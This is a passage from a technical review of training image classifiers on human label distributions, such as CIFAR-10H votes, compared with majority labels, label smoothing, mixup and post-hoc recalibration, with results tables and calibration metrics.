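The ten-seed experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh is a better test because it compares human label distributions with majority labels, label smoothing and mixup under the same conditions. Each run tested the network on the 2,000 CIFAR-10H images left out of training. The last column below is the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty about each image and people's disagreement about it.

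| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | KL divergence from votes | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.575 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.473 | 0.21 |
| Human label distributions | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.356 | 0.39 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.399 | 0.25 |

The comparison with label smoothing gives the clearest evidence that the human votes themselves helped the network recognise more images. Training on human label distributions gave accuracy 1.0 percentage point higher than smoothing, about two and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. Smoothing raised accuracy by only 0.2 points over majority labels, less than the standard error of the difference, so softening alone does not seem to explain the gain of human label distributions over majority labels. Label correction cannot explain that gain either.

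Results on the other measures were similar. Smoothing closed about half of the gap in KL divergence between training on majority labels and training on human label distributions, but only a fifth of the gap in ECE. It also weakened the correlation with human disagreement, from 0.29 to 0.21, whereas training on human votes strengthened it to 0.39. Smoothing softens every label equally, so it cannot teach a network which images are difficult. This may be why it fell well short of human labels in calibration here, while the uniform labels of Collins and colleagues, which softened mostly contested images, matched them.

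Mixup was 1.4 points more accurate than training on human label distributions, a difference of more than four standard errors, and it needed no extra human labels, but its ECE was the worst of the four. For someone who cares only about accuracy, mixup is therefore a cheaper and better option than collecting 50 votes per image. Its accuracy does not show that softening labels is enough, because mixup also produces new training images. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not combine mixup with human labels, which might have produced both the higher accuracy and the better calibration.

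These results come from one type of network and one small training set, and the comparison includes only one version each of smoothing and mixup. A different smoothing strength could considerably change the ECE for smoothing, because ECE depends directly on how confident the network is.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried to test the value of per-image information. They randomly reassigned the human label distributions among all the training images and then used label sampling. Over five seeds, accuracy fell to 12%, just above the 10% expected from guessing. They conclude that matching each image to its own distribution is essential.

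The simpler cause of the collapse is that shuffling gave about nine in ten images votes meant for a different class, because the ten classes are equally common. A picture of a ship might have the label of a frog. With such labels, a network can do no better than give every class a probability of 0.1, which has a cross-entropy of 2.303, close to the shuffled network's loss of 2.297. Hard labels shuffled in the same way would fail too, so this control shows only that labels must usually name the right class.

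Shuffling the distributions only among images of the same class would be more informative. Each cat image would still have a label that mostly favours "cat", and the total softness would stay the same, but the label would no longer describe that image. The class-level labels of Peterson and colleagues come close to this control, because they replace the votes on each image with the average for its class. Models trained on them had nearly the same loss on CIFAR-10.1 as models trained on per-image labels, but a clearly higher loss against human votes.

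### Separating correction from softness

Pavlovic and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from correcting labels. They used handwritten digits, which let them train small networks in a simple setting. The digits came from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial digits. A neural network created each artificial digit by combining its internal descriptions of two different digits, and an existing MNIST classifier supplied its soft label.

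They chose about 5,500 images to cover easy, ambiguous and hard cases, so the MNIST part is much harder than MNIST as a whole. They recruited 480 people in France, Germany and the United States, and excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks. Each image received about six sets of "yes", "no" or "unsure" answers. To make the main version of the human labels, they gave "unsure" half the weight of "yes", rescaled each person's answers to add up to one, and averaged them over the annotators.

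The annotators fully agreed on 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the artificial ones. The new majority label differed from the original on about 33% of the artificial images and 3% of the MNIST images, so label correction could help far more on the artificial images.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks, each with six random seeds, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the human label distributions. They measured accuracy against the new majority labels and split the gain into the part from relabelling (switching from original to majority labels) and the part from softness (switching from majority labels to human label distributions). The table shows the range across the three networks in percentage points.

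| Digits | Test images | Gain from relabelling | Further gain from softness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST | Contested | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Contested | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, relabelling the training images had almost no effect on average, and nearly all of the gain came from softness. CIFAR-10H is similar to MNIST in that its majority labels rarely differ from the originals. Given this and the ten-seed comparison, label correction probably doesn't explain most of the CIFAR-10 gain. On the artificial digits, relabelling mattered most for images that people agreed on, where the original label was often plainly wrong. Softness still added at least four points for every network.

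The MNIST gains are small in absolute terms. Roughly 180 of the 457 test images are contested, so a 2.9-point gain on those images for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, amounts to about five more correct answers per run. Pavlovic and colleagues found statistically significant gains on contested MNIST images for the two more capable networks, but describe the other MNIST gains as modest compared with the variation between runs.

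The original labels in Ambiguous-MNIST were soft, so replacing them with majority labels removed the softness as well as correcting the class. If softness itself helps, the relabelling figures understate the benefit of correction.

Correcting test labels can raise scores without any retraining. The networks scored about three points higher on contested MNIST digits when Pavlovic and colleagues graded them against the new labels instead of the original ones. This happened whichever labels the networks had learned from, so it does not favour soft labels, but it could mislead anyone comparing studies that used different test labels.

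The larger benefit was in KL divergence from human answers. For LeNet on contested MNIST images, the divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with human label distributions, so softening the labels accounted for nearly two-thirds of the fall. On contested artificial digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, the values were 1.61, 0.91 and 0.48. On images that people agreed about, majority labels and human label distributions gave LeNet almost identical divergences: 0.175 and 0.181 for MNIST, and 0.266 and 0.262 for Ambiguous-MNIST.

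This pattern suggests that LeNet learned to be uncertain about the right images, because general softening usually raises the loss on clear ones. The inference is tentative because softening raises that loss only slightly while a network still makes mistakes on clear images, and LeNet misclassified about 5% of the unanimous MNIST digits. The experiment lacked a label-smoothing control, which would have settled the question. It can therefore distinguish the effect of soft labels from that of label correction, but can't show whether the human information in those labels matters beyond the softening.

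The artificial labels partly substitute for that control, since they are soft but contain no human answers. On contested artificial digits, LeNet matched human answers less closely after training on these labels than after training on hard majority labels, with a KL divergence of 1.61 against 0.91. Soft labels evidently do not help much when they favour the wrong digits. However, the artificial labels' most likely digit often differed from the human choice, so the result reflects both misplaced uncertainty and plain errors.

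Accuracy on these digits also depended a lot on which labels counted as correct. On contested images, LeNet trained on the artificial labels scored 88% against artificial labels and 56% against the human majority. LeNet trained on human label distributions scored 59% against artificial labels and 65% against the human majority. Each network did better on the kind of label it had learned from. Networks trained on human votes have the same advantage, to a lesser degree, whenever researchers judge them by how well they predict human votes.

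Pavlovic and colleagues also briefly tested photographs, using the CIFAR-10 images for which Collins and colleagues had asked each annotator for probabilities. They trained four types of network, including a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer, on either majority labels or full distributions. Networks trained on full distributions varied less in confidence across random seeds, and their confidence followed human uncertainty more closely. These findings cover only confidence, not accuracy or KL divergence, so they don't show whether the division between relabelling and softness holds for photographs.

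### Why soft targets can help

Statistical theory offers one reason to expect accurate soft labels to work better than hard ones. Suppose each hard label is a single random answer drawn from the true probabilities for that image. The loss ℓ of a fixed classifier then varies for two reasons, which the law of total variance separates:

Var(ℓ) = E_x[Var_y(ℓ | x)] + Var_x(E_y[ℓ | x])

Here x is the image and y is the label. The first term comes from the randomness of which label an image receives when several are possible, and the second comes from differences between images. Training on the true probabilities removes the first term and leaves the expected loss unchanged. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits this argument to Menon and colleagues (2021), who used it to explain why one network can learn well from another's predictions.

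For the blurred photograph with a 60/30/10 vote, a classifier that predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) gets a loss of 0.11, 2.53 or 3.91 if the label is one randomly chosen vote, depending on whether that person said cat, dog or deer. The human label distribution always gives the weighted average, 1.21. Soft labels therefore provide a steadier estimate of how good the classifier is, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) likewise presents lower variance as one of the main explanations for their benefit. An image with unanimous votes has no such variation to remove, so the benefit should be concentrated in the minority of CIFAR-10H images with substantial disagreement.

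Label sampling reintroduces this randomness at each step, yet it performed as well as soft labels or better. This is compatible with the theory, because the network receives a new draw on every pass and the draws average out over a long training run. The randomness is harmful when an image keeps the same randomly drawn label throughout training.

The argument applies less well to majority labels, because their main problem is bias, not variance. Lower variance also does not guarantee higher accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* notes that the argument lacked a reason why minimising this loss should improve accuracy, but credits later work with providing one.

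The theory also doesn't require the soft labels to come from people. According to *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021), soft labels both supervise a network and regularise it, which limits overfitting. A somewhat inaccurate soft label could therefore still help if the regularisation does more good than the inaccuracy does harm.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) calculates how many neurons a simple two-layer network needs to keep its classification error on the training images below ε. If γ measures how far apart two classes lie, the bound grows as 1/(γ²ε) for soft labels and as 1/γ⁴ for hard labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training with soft labels therefore needs fewer neurons when the classes are hard to separate. In an experiment on telling digits above 4 from the rest, a network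 with four neurons was 88.8% accurate with hard labels and 95.6% accurate with soft labels from a larger network. With eight neurons, the accuracies were 95.8% and 96.6%.

This result's assumptions do not match human label distributions. It covers two classes that an infinitely wide network can separate perfectly. Its soft labels come from that network and always favour the correct class, whereas people labelling CIFAR-10H choose among ten classes and sometimes favour the wrong one. The CIFAR-10H experiments also used large networks, while the benefit in the digit experiment was greatest for a tiny one. The analysis confirms that soft labels can help even when they do not come from people.

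The simulation by de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, is closer to human voting because its classes overlap. They drew points from two bell-shaped clouds in two dimensions and estimated the centre of each cloud. With hard labels, they averaged the points belonging to each class. With soft labels, they averaged all the points, weighting each by its exact probability of belonging to the class. Over 100,000 repetitions, soft labels gave more accurate estimates at every sample size, from 4 points to 10,000, though the advantage shrank towards zero as the number of points grew.

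De Vries and Thierens explain this by how much information one soft label carries. A point with the soft label (0.75, 0.25) is equivalent to four hard-labelled points in the same place, three from one class and one from the other. With enough data, nearby hard labels provide that information anyway. When de Vries and Thierens added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels, accurate hard labels outperformed them once the sample was large enough. These errors are only slightly larger than the sampling error in a vote share based on 50 people, which is up to 0.07. The simulation is far simpler than image classification, but it gives a reason to expect human votes to help most with training sets as small as the 8,000 or 9,000 images in the CIFAR-10H experiments.

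## Are classifiers trained on human answers better calibrated?

A classifier's probabilities can be good in two ways. Its confidence can match how often it is right, so people know when to trust it, or its probabilities can match the shares of people who would choose each class. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers read the same numbers both ways. If a model gives cat and dog 0.5 each, people may be split over the picture, or the model may just be bad at telling cats from dogs. The paper recommends using the probabilities to represent human variation, and a separate method, such as a second model that predicts errors, to decide when to trust an answer.

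Training on human label distributions brings a classifier's probabilities closer to human answers. Adjusting an ordinary classifier after training achieves much of the same improvement with far fewer resources.

### One photograph, two targets

Suppose 60% of people label each photograph in a large test set "cat" and 40% label it "dog". The majority label is always "cat". The three models below always predict "cat", but they assign different probabilities to cat, dog and truck.

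| | Confident model (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Matching model (0.60, 0.40, 0) | Model with misplaced doubt (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, majority label counts as correct | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ECE, one random person's answer counts as correct | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score against the votes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence from the votes | 1.18 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Entropy (the votes have 0.67) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

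If the majority label counts as correct, both models are right every time. The confident model is 98% sure, so its calibration is nearly perfect, while the matching model is only 60% sure and looks badly underconfident, even though it reproduces the votes exactly. If the correct label is instead the one chosen by a random person, "cat" is right 60% of the time, and the matching model is perfectly calibrated.

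ECE uses only the probability of the top class, so it cannot distinguish the model that matches the human votes from the one that confuses cats with trucks. It also averages over images. Suppose everyone voted "cat" on half the photographs and 60% did on the other half. A model that was 80% sure of "cat" on every photograph would have an ECE of zero when scored against a randomly chosen human answer for each, even though it would not match the votes on any of them.

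The Brier score compares the whole list of probabilities. For a prediction q and a soft label p it is:

Brier = Σ_k (q_k − p_k)²

Researchers average the Brier score over the test images. Zero means the model's probabilities match the human answers exactly, and the largest possible value is 2. Because the score squares each error, errors on rarely chosen classes have little effect. If two of 50 people choose deer and a model gives deer a probability of one in a million, that class adds 0.0016 to the Brier score. It adds 0.42 to the KL divergence, which grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero, so a few stray clicks can change the KL divergence substantially.

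Entropy correlation measures whether a model is more uncertain about the images that people disagree on more. It doesn't measure which classes the model is uncertain between or whether its overall confidence is right, so a model that is uncertain between the wrong classes could still score well.

These differences can change which method looks best. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's ten-seed comparison, mixup had a slightly lower Brier score than training on human label distributions (0.150 against 0.155), but a higher KL divergence and an ECE five times as large. The Brier score also depends heavily on picking the right class, which mixup did more often.

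### Should anyone measure ECE where people disagree?

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues against using ordinary calibration measures for data on which people disagree. Its premise is that a classifier that predicts the human label distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. Such a classifier has 100% accuracy against majority labels, but its average confidence is below 100% whenever people disagree, so its ECE is above zero. To lower its ECE, it would have to move its probabilities away from the human answers.

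They tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The dataset's creators chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Predictions that exactly matched the distribution of human answers had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model that agreed with the majority on only 74% of the pairs, had a better ECE of 0.14.

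Baan and colleagues then adjusted RoBERTa's confidence with temperature scaling, which reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. The average distance between the model's predictions and the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The adjustment left fewer very poor matches, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with the human answers on each item instead, using entropy, the ranking of the classes and the distance between the two distributions. Pavlovic and colleagues accept the argument and use KL divergence as their main measure for digits.

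The problem is smaller for CIFAR-10H because people agree more. The most popular label gets 95.44% of the votes on average, so a network that reproduced the votes exactly would have an ECE of about 0.046 against majority labels. Once a network's ECE is that low, reducing it further may not bring the network closer to human perception.

One reply keeps ECE but changes what counts as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* draws a random human answer for each image, computes ECE against these answers, and averages the result over 100 draws. A classifier whose predictions exactly match the votes then scores zero apart from sampling noise, as Baan and colleagues require. The score also measures how overconfident the classifier would seem to someone who checked each prediction with one person, but it still ignores every class except the top one.

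A different objection applies when each item has a true label and annotators sometimes get it wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) derives the resulting bias for two classes. If an annotator says "yes" to a fraction a of the true negatives and a fraction b of the true positives, then they will say "yes" to a + (b − a)m of a set of items in which a share m is truly positive. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and m = 0.9, this gives 0.82, so a model that correctly reports 90% confidence would look overconfident by eight percentage points against these labels. The derivation assumes that error rates depend only on the true class, but people make more mistakes on blurred photographs.

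The right measure for CIFAR-10H depends on what the classifier is for. Each photograph shows a particular animal or vehicle, so if the goal is to identify it, the relevant measures are accuracy and calibration against the true class, even where people are fooled. To test how well a classifier predicts what people will see, or which images they will disagree about, researchers should compare all of the classifier's predicted probabilities with the human votes. Evidence that soft labels improve this match does not by itself show that the classifier's confidence has become a better guide to the true class.

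### Soft labels without an accuracy gain

Singh and colleagues tested how closely classifiers' predictions matched human votes on a deliberately difficult subset of CIFAR-10H. They sorted the images into ten levels of disagreement and took up to 200 from each, for a total of 1,103. The average entropy of the votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24, about three times the average for the full set.

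They used the labels to train only a small two-layer classifier on top of DINOv2 Small, an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures. They kept DINOv2 Small's parameters fixed, so the labels could affect the final classifier but not the visual features underneath. The results below are averages over ten random seeds.

| Measure | Majority labels | Human label distributions |
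|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| KL divergence from votes | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.353 | 0.493 |

The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.55). Its 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of 1.0, so a gain as large as the 1.2 points Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found when training from scratch is unlikely here. Soft labels may help less here because a classifier trained on fixed, pretrained features has less overfitting for them to reduce. The "improved robustness" that Singh and colleagues report is only slower overfitting.

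The improvement in KL divergence on CIFAR-10H is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32% across their three datasets, but the values they list give 32% for CIFAR-10H alone. The reductions for their two text datasets are smaller, at 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for a set of politeness ratings, so the average of the three is 20%.

Some of the fall in KL divergence may not come from human information. The researchers did not include a label-smoothing control or adjust confidence after training. They also chose training settings separately for each kind of label. The majority-label classifier had a learning rate ten times as high, which could have made its predictions more extreme.

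The higher entropy correlation is better evidence that the classifier learned which images people find ambiguous, because softening every prediction barely changes which images a model is most uncertain about. With two classes, dividing all logits by the same number leaves the order of the images by uncertainty unchanged. With ten classes, however, the order can change somewhat, and Singh and colleagues use a Pearson correlation, which also depends on the spacing between values. The result still agrees with the ten-seed comparison, where human label distributions also raised the rank correlation, a measure that depends only on order.

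### Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling divides the logits of a finished classifier by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes predictions softer, and one below 1 makes them sharper. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does too. Researchers choose the temperature by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images that the classifier did not train on, which takes very little computing.

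The best T depends on whether it is fitted to majority labels or to the full distribution of human answers. On a photograph with 60/40 votes, fitting to the majority label pushes T down because higher confidence in that label always improves the fit. The human distribution is best matched by a confidence of 0.6, which usually requires a higher T. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows this conflict on artificial data in which one group of points has a 70/30 split. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against random human answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

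A single temperature also scales the logits for every image by the same factor, whether the image is ambiguous or clear. Suppose the cat logit is 2 above the dog logit on the 60/40 photograph, giving a confidence of 0.88. A temperature of 4.9 would lower this to 0.60. On a sharp photograph of a cat with a logit difference of 6, the same temperature would lower a well-founded confidence of 0.998 to 0.77.

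*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much is lost by fitting the temperature to hard labels. Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, with three seeds each. For each network, he fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to the human label distributions of half the CIFAR-10H images. He then used the Brier score to compare both versions with the human votes on the other half.

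Using the human-label temperature instead of the hard-label temperature lowered the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For ResNet-50, the score fell from 0.139 to 0.136. The human-label temperatures were 26% to 32% higher, but this extra softening made little difference on images that people mostly agree about. Isotonic regression, a more flexible adjustment that fits a rising step function for each class, gave almost the same gaps.

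The gaps were far larger in language, ranging from 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI. People disagree more about those sentence pairs, so majority labels misrepresent their answers more. The choice of examples may also contribute, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs picked for disagreement, while ordinary validation data contain many easy ones. The largest gaps came from models that were right on only about half the pairs.

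The small gap on CIFAR-10H does not mean that temperature scaling makes soft-label training unnecessary. Dogah compared hard-label scaling with the best single temperature, not with the best possible predictions. With that temperature, ResNet-50 still had a Brier score of 0.136. Random variation in about 50 votes per image can explain less than 0.002 of this, so almost all of it comes from misclassified images and misplaced uncertainty. Changing the temperature cannot correct the misclassifications and can do little about the misplaced uncertainty.

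### Recalibration with human answers

More elaborate adjustments can use human answers directly. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* fitted several to 5,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested them on the other 5,000. Monte Carlo Temperature Scaling fits one temperature to randomly drawn human answers. One answer per image is enough because the errors of individual draws average out over thousands of images. Dirichlet-Soft uses the full human label distributions to fit 110 adjustable numbers that mix and shift the ten logits. It can learn, for example, that some "cat" probability should usually go to "dog".

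Label-Smooth Temperature Scaling is the method mentioned earlier that needs no vote shares. It measures the network's average uncertainty about the majority label, smooths all the labels by that amount, and fits a temperature to the smoothed labels. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, with ECE measured against randomly chosen human answers and the other two metrics against the full distributions of answers.

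| Adjustment | Labels used to fit it | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.97% | 0.120 | 0.692 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | Majority labels | 4.29% | 0.112 | 0.363 |
| Label-Smooth Temperature Scaling | Smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 0.109 | 0.293 |
| Monte Carlo Temperature Scaling | One human answer per image | 1.45% | 0.111 | 0.296 |
| Dirichlet-Soft | Human label distributions | 1.25% | 0.109 | 0.271 |

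Ordinary temperature scaling barely improved ECE, which makes human answers seem essential. But it achieved 78% of the total fall in cross-entropy between no adjustment and Dirichlet-Soft, which makes them seem much less important. Because the entropy of the votes is fixed, any fall in cross-entropy is an equal fall in KL divergence. The Brier score changed little after ordinary temperature scaling, consistent with Dogah's small gap.

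Label-Smooth Temperature Scaling achieved over 90% of the improvement on both ECE and cross-entropy without vote shares. It did less well on the vision transformer, where its ECE was 2.37%, compared with 0.72% for Dirichlet-Soft. When the amount of smoothing was fixed at 10% instead of set to the network's average uncertainty, ECE for the ResNet-50 rose to 7.44%, worse than with ordinary temperature scaling. The method therefore relies on the network's average uncertainty being close to people's average disagreement, which can't be checked without collecting some human answers.

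### Choosing between recalibration and soft-label training

Direct comparisons of the two approaches exist for text. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two otherwise identical networks, one on majority labels and one on human label distributions, and tried the same adjustments on both.

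| Training labels | Adjustment after training | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | None | 0.294 |
| Majority labels | Temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 |
| Majority labels | 12-number formula fitted to human distributions | 0.144 |
| Human label distributions | None | 0.155 |
| Human label distributions | 12-number formula fitted to human distributions | 0.137 |

Soft-label training nearly halves the error when neither network is adjusted, but its advantage shrinks to 0.007 when both are adjusted in the same way. Although this gain is statistically reliable, the recalibrated majority-label network already does better than the unadjusted soft-label one. Bisharat and colleagues estimate that even a network that perfectly predicted how people in general would vote would have a Brier score of 0.069, because five votes are a small sample. Temperature scaling achieved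 50% of the possible improvement down to that score, the fitted formula 67%, and soft-label training with the formula 70%. On two other text datasets, about irony and abuse, soft-label training again added only four or five percentage points to the best result from recalibration alone.

An earlier comparison is more favourable to training. *Capturing Label Distribution* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) started with RoBERTa models trained on single labels. On the ChaosNLI pairs from one source, temperature scaling reduced KL divergence from 0.548 to 0.281. Replacing 10,000 singly labelled training examples with 1,000 that had ten labels each, and fine-tuning on these, reduced it to 0.203. Accuracy against the new majority labels also rose from 71% to 74%, which temperature scaling cannot achieve. However, the 1,000 examples came from ChaosNLI itself, so part of the gain may have come from training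 on the same type of sentence pair.

Zhang and colleagues also tried label smoothing as an alternative to temperature scaling. They set the amount of smoothing so that the model's average entropy matched that of the human answers. Despite this match, the smoothed model was not confident about any example, so its pattern of uncertainty still differed from people's. After fine-tuning on several labels per example, the model was confident about some pairs and uncertain about others, much as people were.

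For images like those in CIFAR-10H, recalibration is the sensible first step for anyone who already has an accurate classifier and mainly wants its confidence to be right on average. It needs no retraining and few labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, the methods that use human answers brought ECE below 2% with about 250 images. Soft-label training is more useful for identifying which images people will dispute, or when the training set is small enough for accuracy to improve as well. The first benefit may not extend to every task. On the Instagram comments, the rank correlation between the network's confidence and people's disagreement was about 0.12 whichever labels it was trained on. This may be because disagreement about an insult depends more on who is reading it, whereas blur is visible in the photograph.

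None of these studies directly compares soft-label training with recalibrating a majority-label network on images. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* leaves soft-label training out of its experiments, while Singh and colleagues and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not recalibrate their majority-label networks. Soft-label training reduced KL divergence by 0.19 in one of those two experiments and 0.22 in the other. Temperature scaling alone reduced it by 0.33 for the ResNet-50. The networks and training sets differ too much to show which method works better, but a reduction of that size could account for all of the apparent benefit of soft labels on this measure. A fair test would train the same network on the same CIFAR-10H images with each kind of label, fit the same adjustments to both versions on separate images, and compare their KL divergence and rank correlation on a third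 set.

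## Do the benefits appear on other kinds of images?

Training on human label distributions has raised accuracy on photographs of faces and outdoor scenes, but not on satellite images. It has more consistently improved predictions of how people's votes are split among the labels. The experiments differ in how many people labelled each image, how reliable those people were, and whether the network had already trained on a large image collection, which gives some clues about when the method works.

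### Accuracy on faces, cities and X-rays

In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried soft-label training on facial expressions three years before CIFAR-10H appeared. They started with FER, a set of face photographs collected through web searches for emotional keywords. They asked ten crowd workers to choose one of eight emotions for each face, and called the relabelled set FER+. They trained a convolutional network from scratch on about 35,000 images, five times for each of four methods.

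Training on human label distributions and training on sampled labels each gave accuracy more than one percentage point higher than training on majority labels. The reported t-value of about 3.1 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.015. The fourth method, which accepted any emotion that more than 30% of the workers had chosen, was less accurate than the two that used the vote shares.

Barsoum and colleagues trained their network on almost four times as many images as Peterson and colleagues did, so the benefit is not limited to training sets of 9,000 images. Correcting FER's old labels cannot explain the gain, because the control was trained on the majority label from the same ten votes. However, Barsoum and colleagues did not test label smoothing, so softening every label by the same amount might have worked just as well.

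*Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022) found no clear gain in accuracy from using soft labels instead of one-hot labels on satellite images. Each image covers a square of land 320 metres across, and the classes are types of urban area, such as "compact low-rise" and "open midrise". Ten remote sensing experts voted on the labels. Koller and colleagues trained a network on images from ten urban areas and tested it on eight others, five times with each kind of label.

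Accuracy was 68.4% with majority labels and 67.0% with human label distributions. The difference is only about half its standard error, so it isn't evidence that either is better. When every class counted equally, regardless of how common it was, majority labels with label smoothing scored highest at 50.3%, compared with 45.8% for human label distributions and 42.9% for plain majority labels.

The voting method may have limited the benefit. The experts labelled whole areas of similar land, and every image cut from an area received the same ten votes. The dataset therefore has far fewer separate human label distributions than images, and the votes don't capture differences in difficulty between images from the same area.

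Results on medical images depend on how the network learns from the annotations. *Learn2Agree* (2021) compared majority labels with all the individual annotations on MURA, a set of bone X-rays. If every image has the same number of annotations, training on all of them with the usual loss has the same minimum as soft-label training. With that loss, the agreement ratio (higher is better) was 0.762 for majority labels and 0.756 for all annotations, but only the majority-label network had an adjustment for unequal class sizes. With a loss that rewards agreement beyond chance, the ratio was 0.764 for majority labels and 0.775 for all annotations. These differences are too small and too dependent on the training method to show that either kind of label is better for X-rays.

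Galaxy images seem ideal for testing soft labels, because online projects such as Galaxy Zoo have collected many volunteer votes on galaxy shapes. However, *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) used hard labels because they are more direct to train on, and compared different minimum levels of annotator agreement. Its results therefore do not show whether vote shares would have worked better.

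### Predicting how people vote

In the satellite experiment, Koller and colleagues applied temperature scaling both to networks trained on majority labels and to networks trained on human label distributions, a comparison that the CIFAR-10H studies lack. The table shows cross-entropy against the experts' votes and ECE against the majority labels.

| Training labels | Adjustment | Cross-entropy | ECE |
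|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | None | 1.38 | 9.8% |
| Majority labels | Temperature scaling | 1.17 | 4.2% |
| Majority labels | Label smoothing and temperature scaling | 1.18 | 3.2% |
| Human label distributions | None | 1.21 | 5.8% |
| Human label distributions | Temperature scaling | 1.07 | 5.9% |
| Human label distributions | Label smoothing and temperature scaling | 1.05 | 4.2% |

With temperature scaling alone, the majority-label network's predictions were slightly closer to the experts' votes than those of the soft-label network with no adjustments. But the soft-label network did better when both had the same adjustments. With smoothing and temperature scaling, its cross-entropy was 0.13 lower, a difference of about six standard errors if the reported spreads are standard deviations. Training on the experts' votes therefore gave a benefit that these two adjustments did not.

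Majority labels with both adjustments gave the lowest ECE, but the runs varied too much to distinguish 3.2% from 4.2%. An ECE based on majority labels also penalises a network for matching divided votes. Koller and colleagues fitted the temperatures on images from the same cities as the test images, so recalibration might work less well in a city with no labelled images.

*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of images in a benchmark of ten datasets. The table below omits three of these, which contain synthetic shapes and plants. Its last column gives the average share of annotators who chose the majority label.

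| Images | Number of images | Classes | Annotations per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to pigs' tails | 10,237 | 4 | 7 | 65% |
| Quality of MRI scans | 310 | 2 | 100 | 72% |
| Life on the seafloor | 4,867 | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Collagen fibres in mice | 7,240 | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| Injuries to turkeys | 8,040 | 3 | 15 | 92% |
| Plankton | 12,280 | 10 | 24 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 10 | 51 | 95% |

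Annotators disagree far more on most of these datasets than on CIFAR-10H. In each of 3,456 experiments, Schmarje and colleagues drew a limited number of human annotations and used one of 20 methods to turn them into training labels. They then trained a fixed network on those labels and compared its predictions with the full distribution of annotations on held-out images.

Median accuracy rose from about 55% to 69% as the share of labelled training images increased to 100%, with one annotation per image. Ten annotations per image raised it only to about 72%. Extra annotations correct mistakes as well as soften labels, so this gain of about three points does not measure the value of soft labels.

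Two versions of pseudo-labelling, a method in which one network's predictions become the training labels for a second, give a better comparison. One version trained the first network on hard labels and the other trained it on soft labels. With ten annotations per image, the hard-label version had an average KL divergence 0.28 higher than a network trained directly on the vote shares, while the soft-label version matched that network. With one annotation per image, both versions started from the same hard labels, and their results were almost equal. This suggests that the vote shares caused the gap, rather than some other difference between the versions.

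The other methods did not improve on vote shares either. With ten annotations per image, even algorithms designed to correct noisy labels gave a higher KL divergence than training directly on the shares. This is partly because the benchmark scores predictions against the annotators' votes, so an algorithm that fixed the annotators' mistakes would score worse. When Schmarje and colleagues limited the total number of annotations to the number of images in the training and validation sets, hard and soft labels gave similar accuracy.

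### When disagreement comes from mistakes

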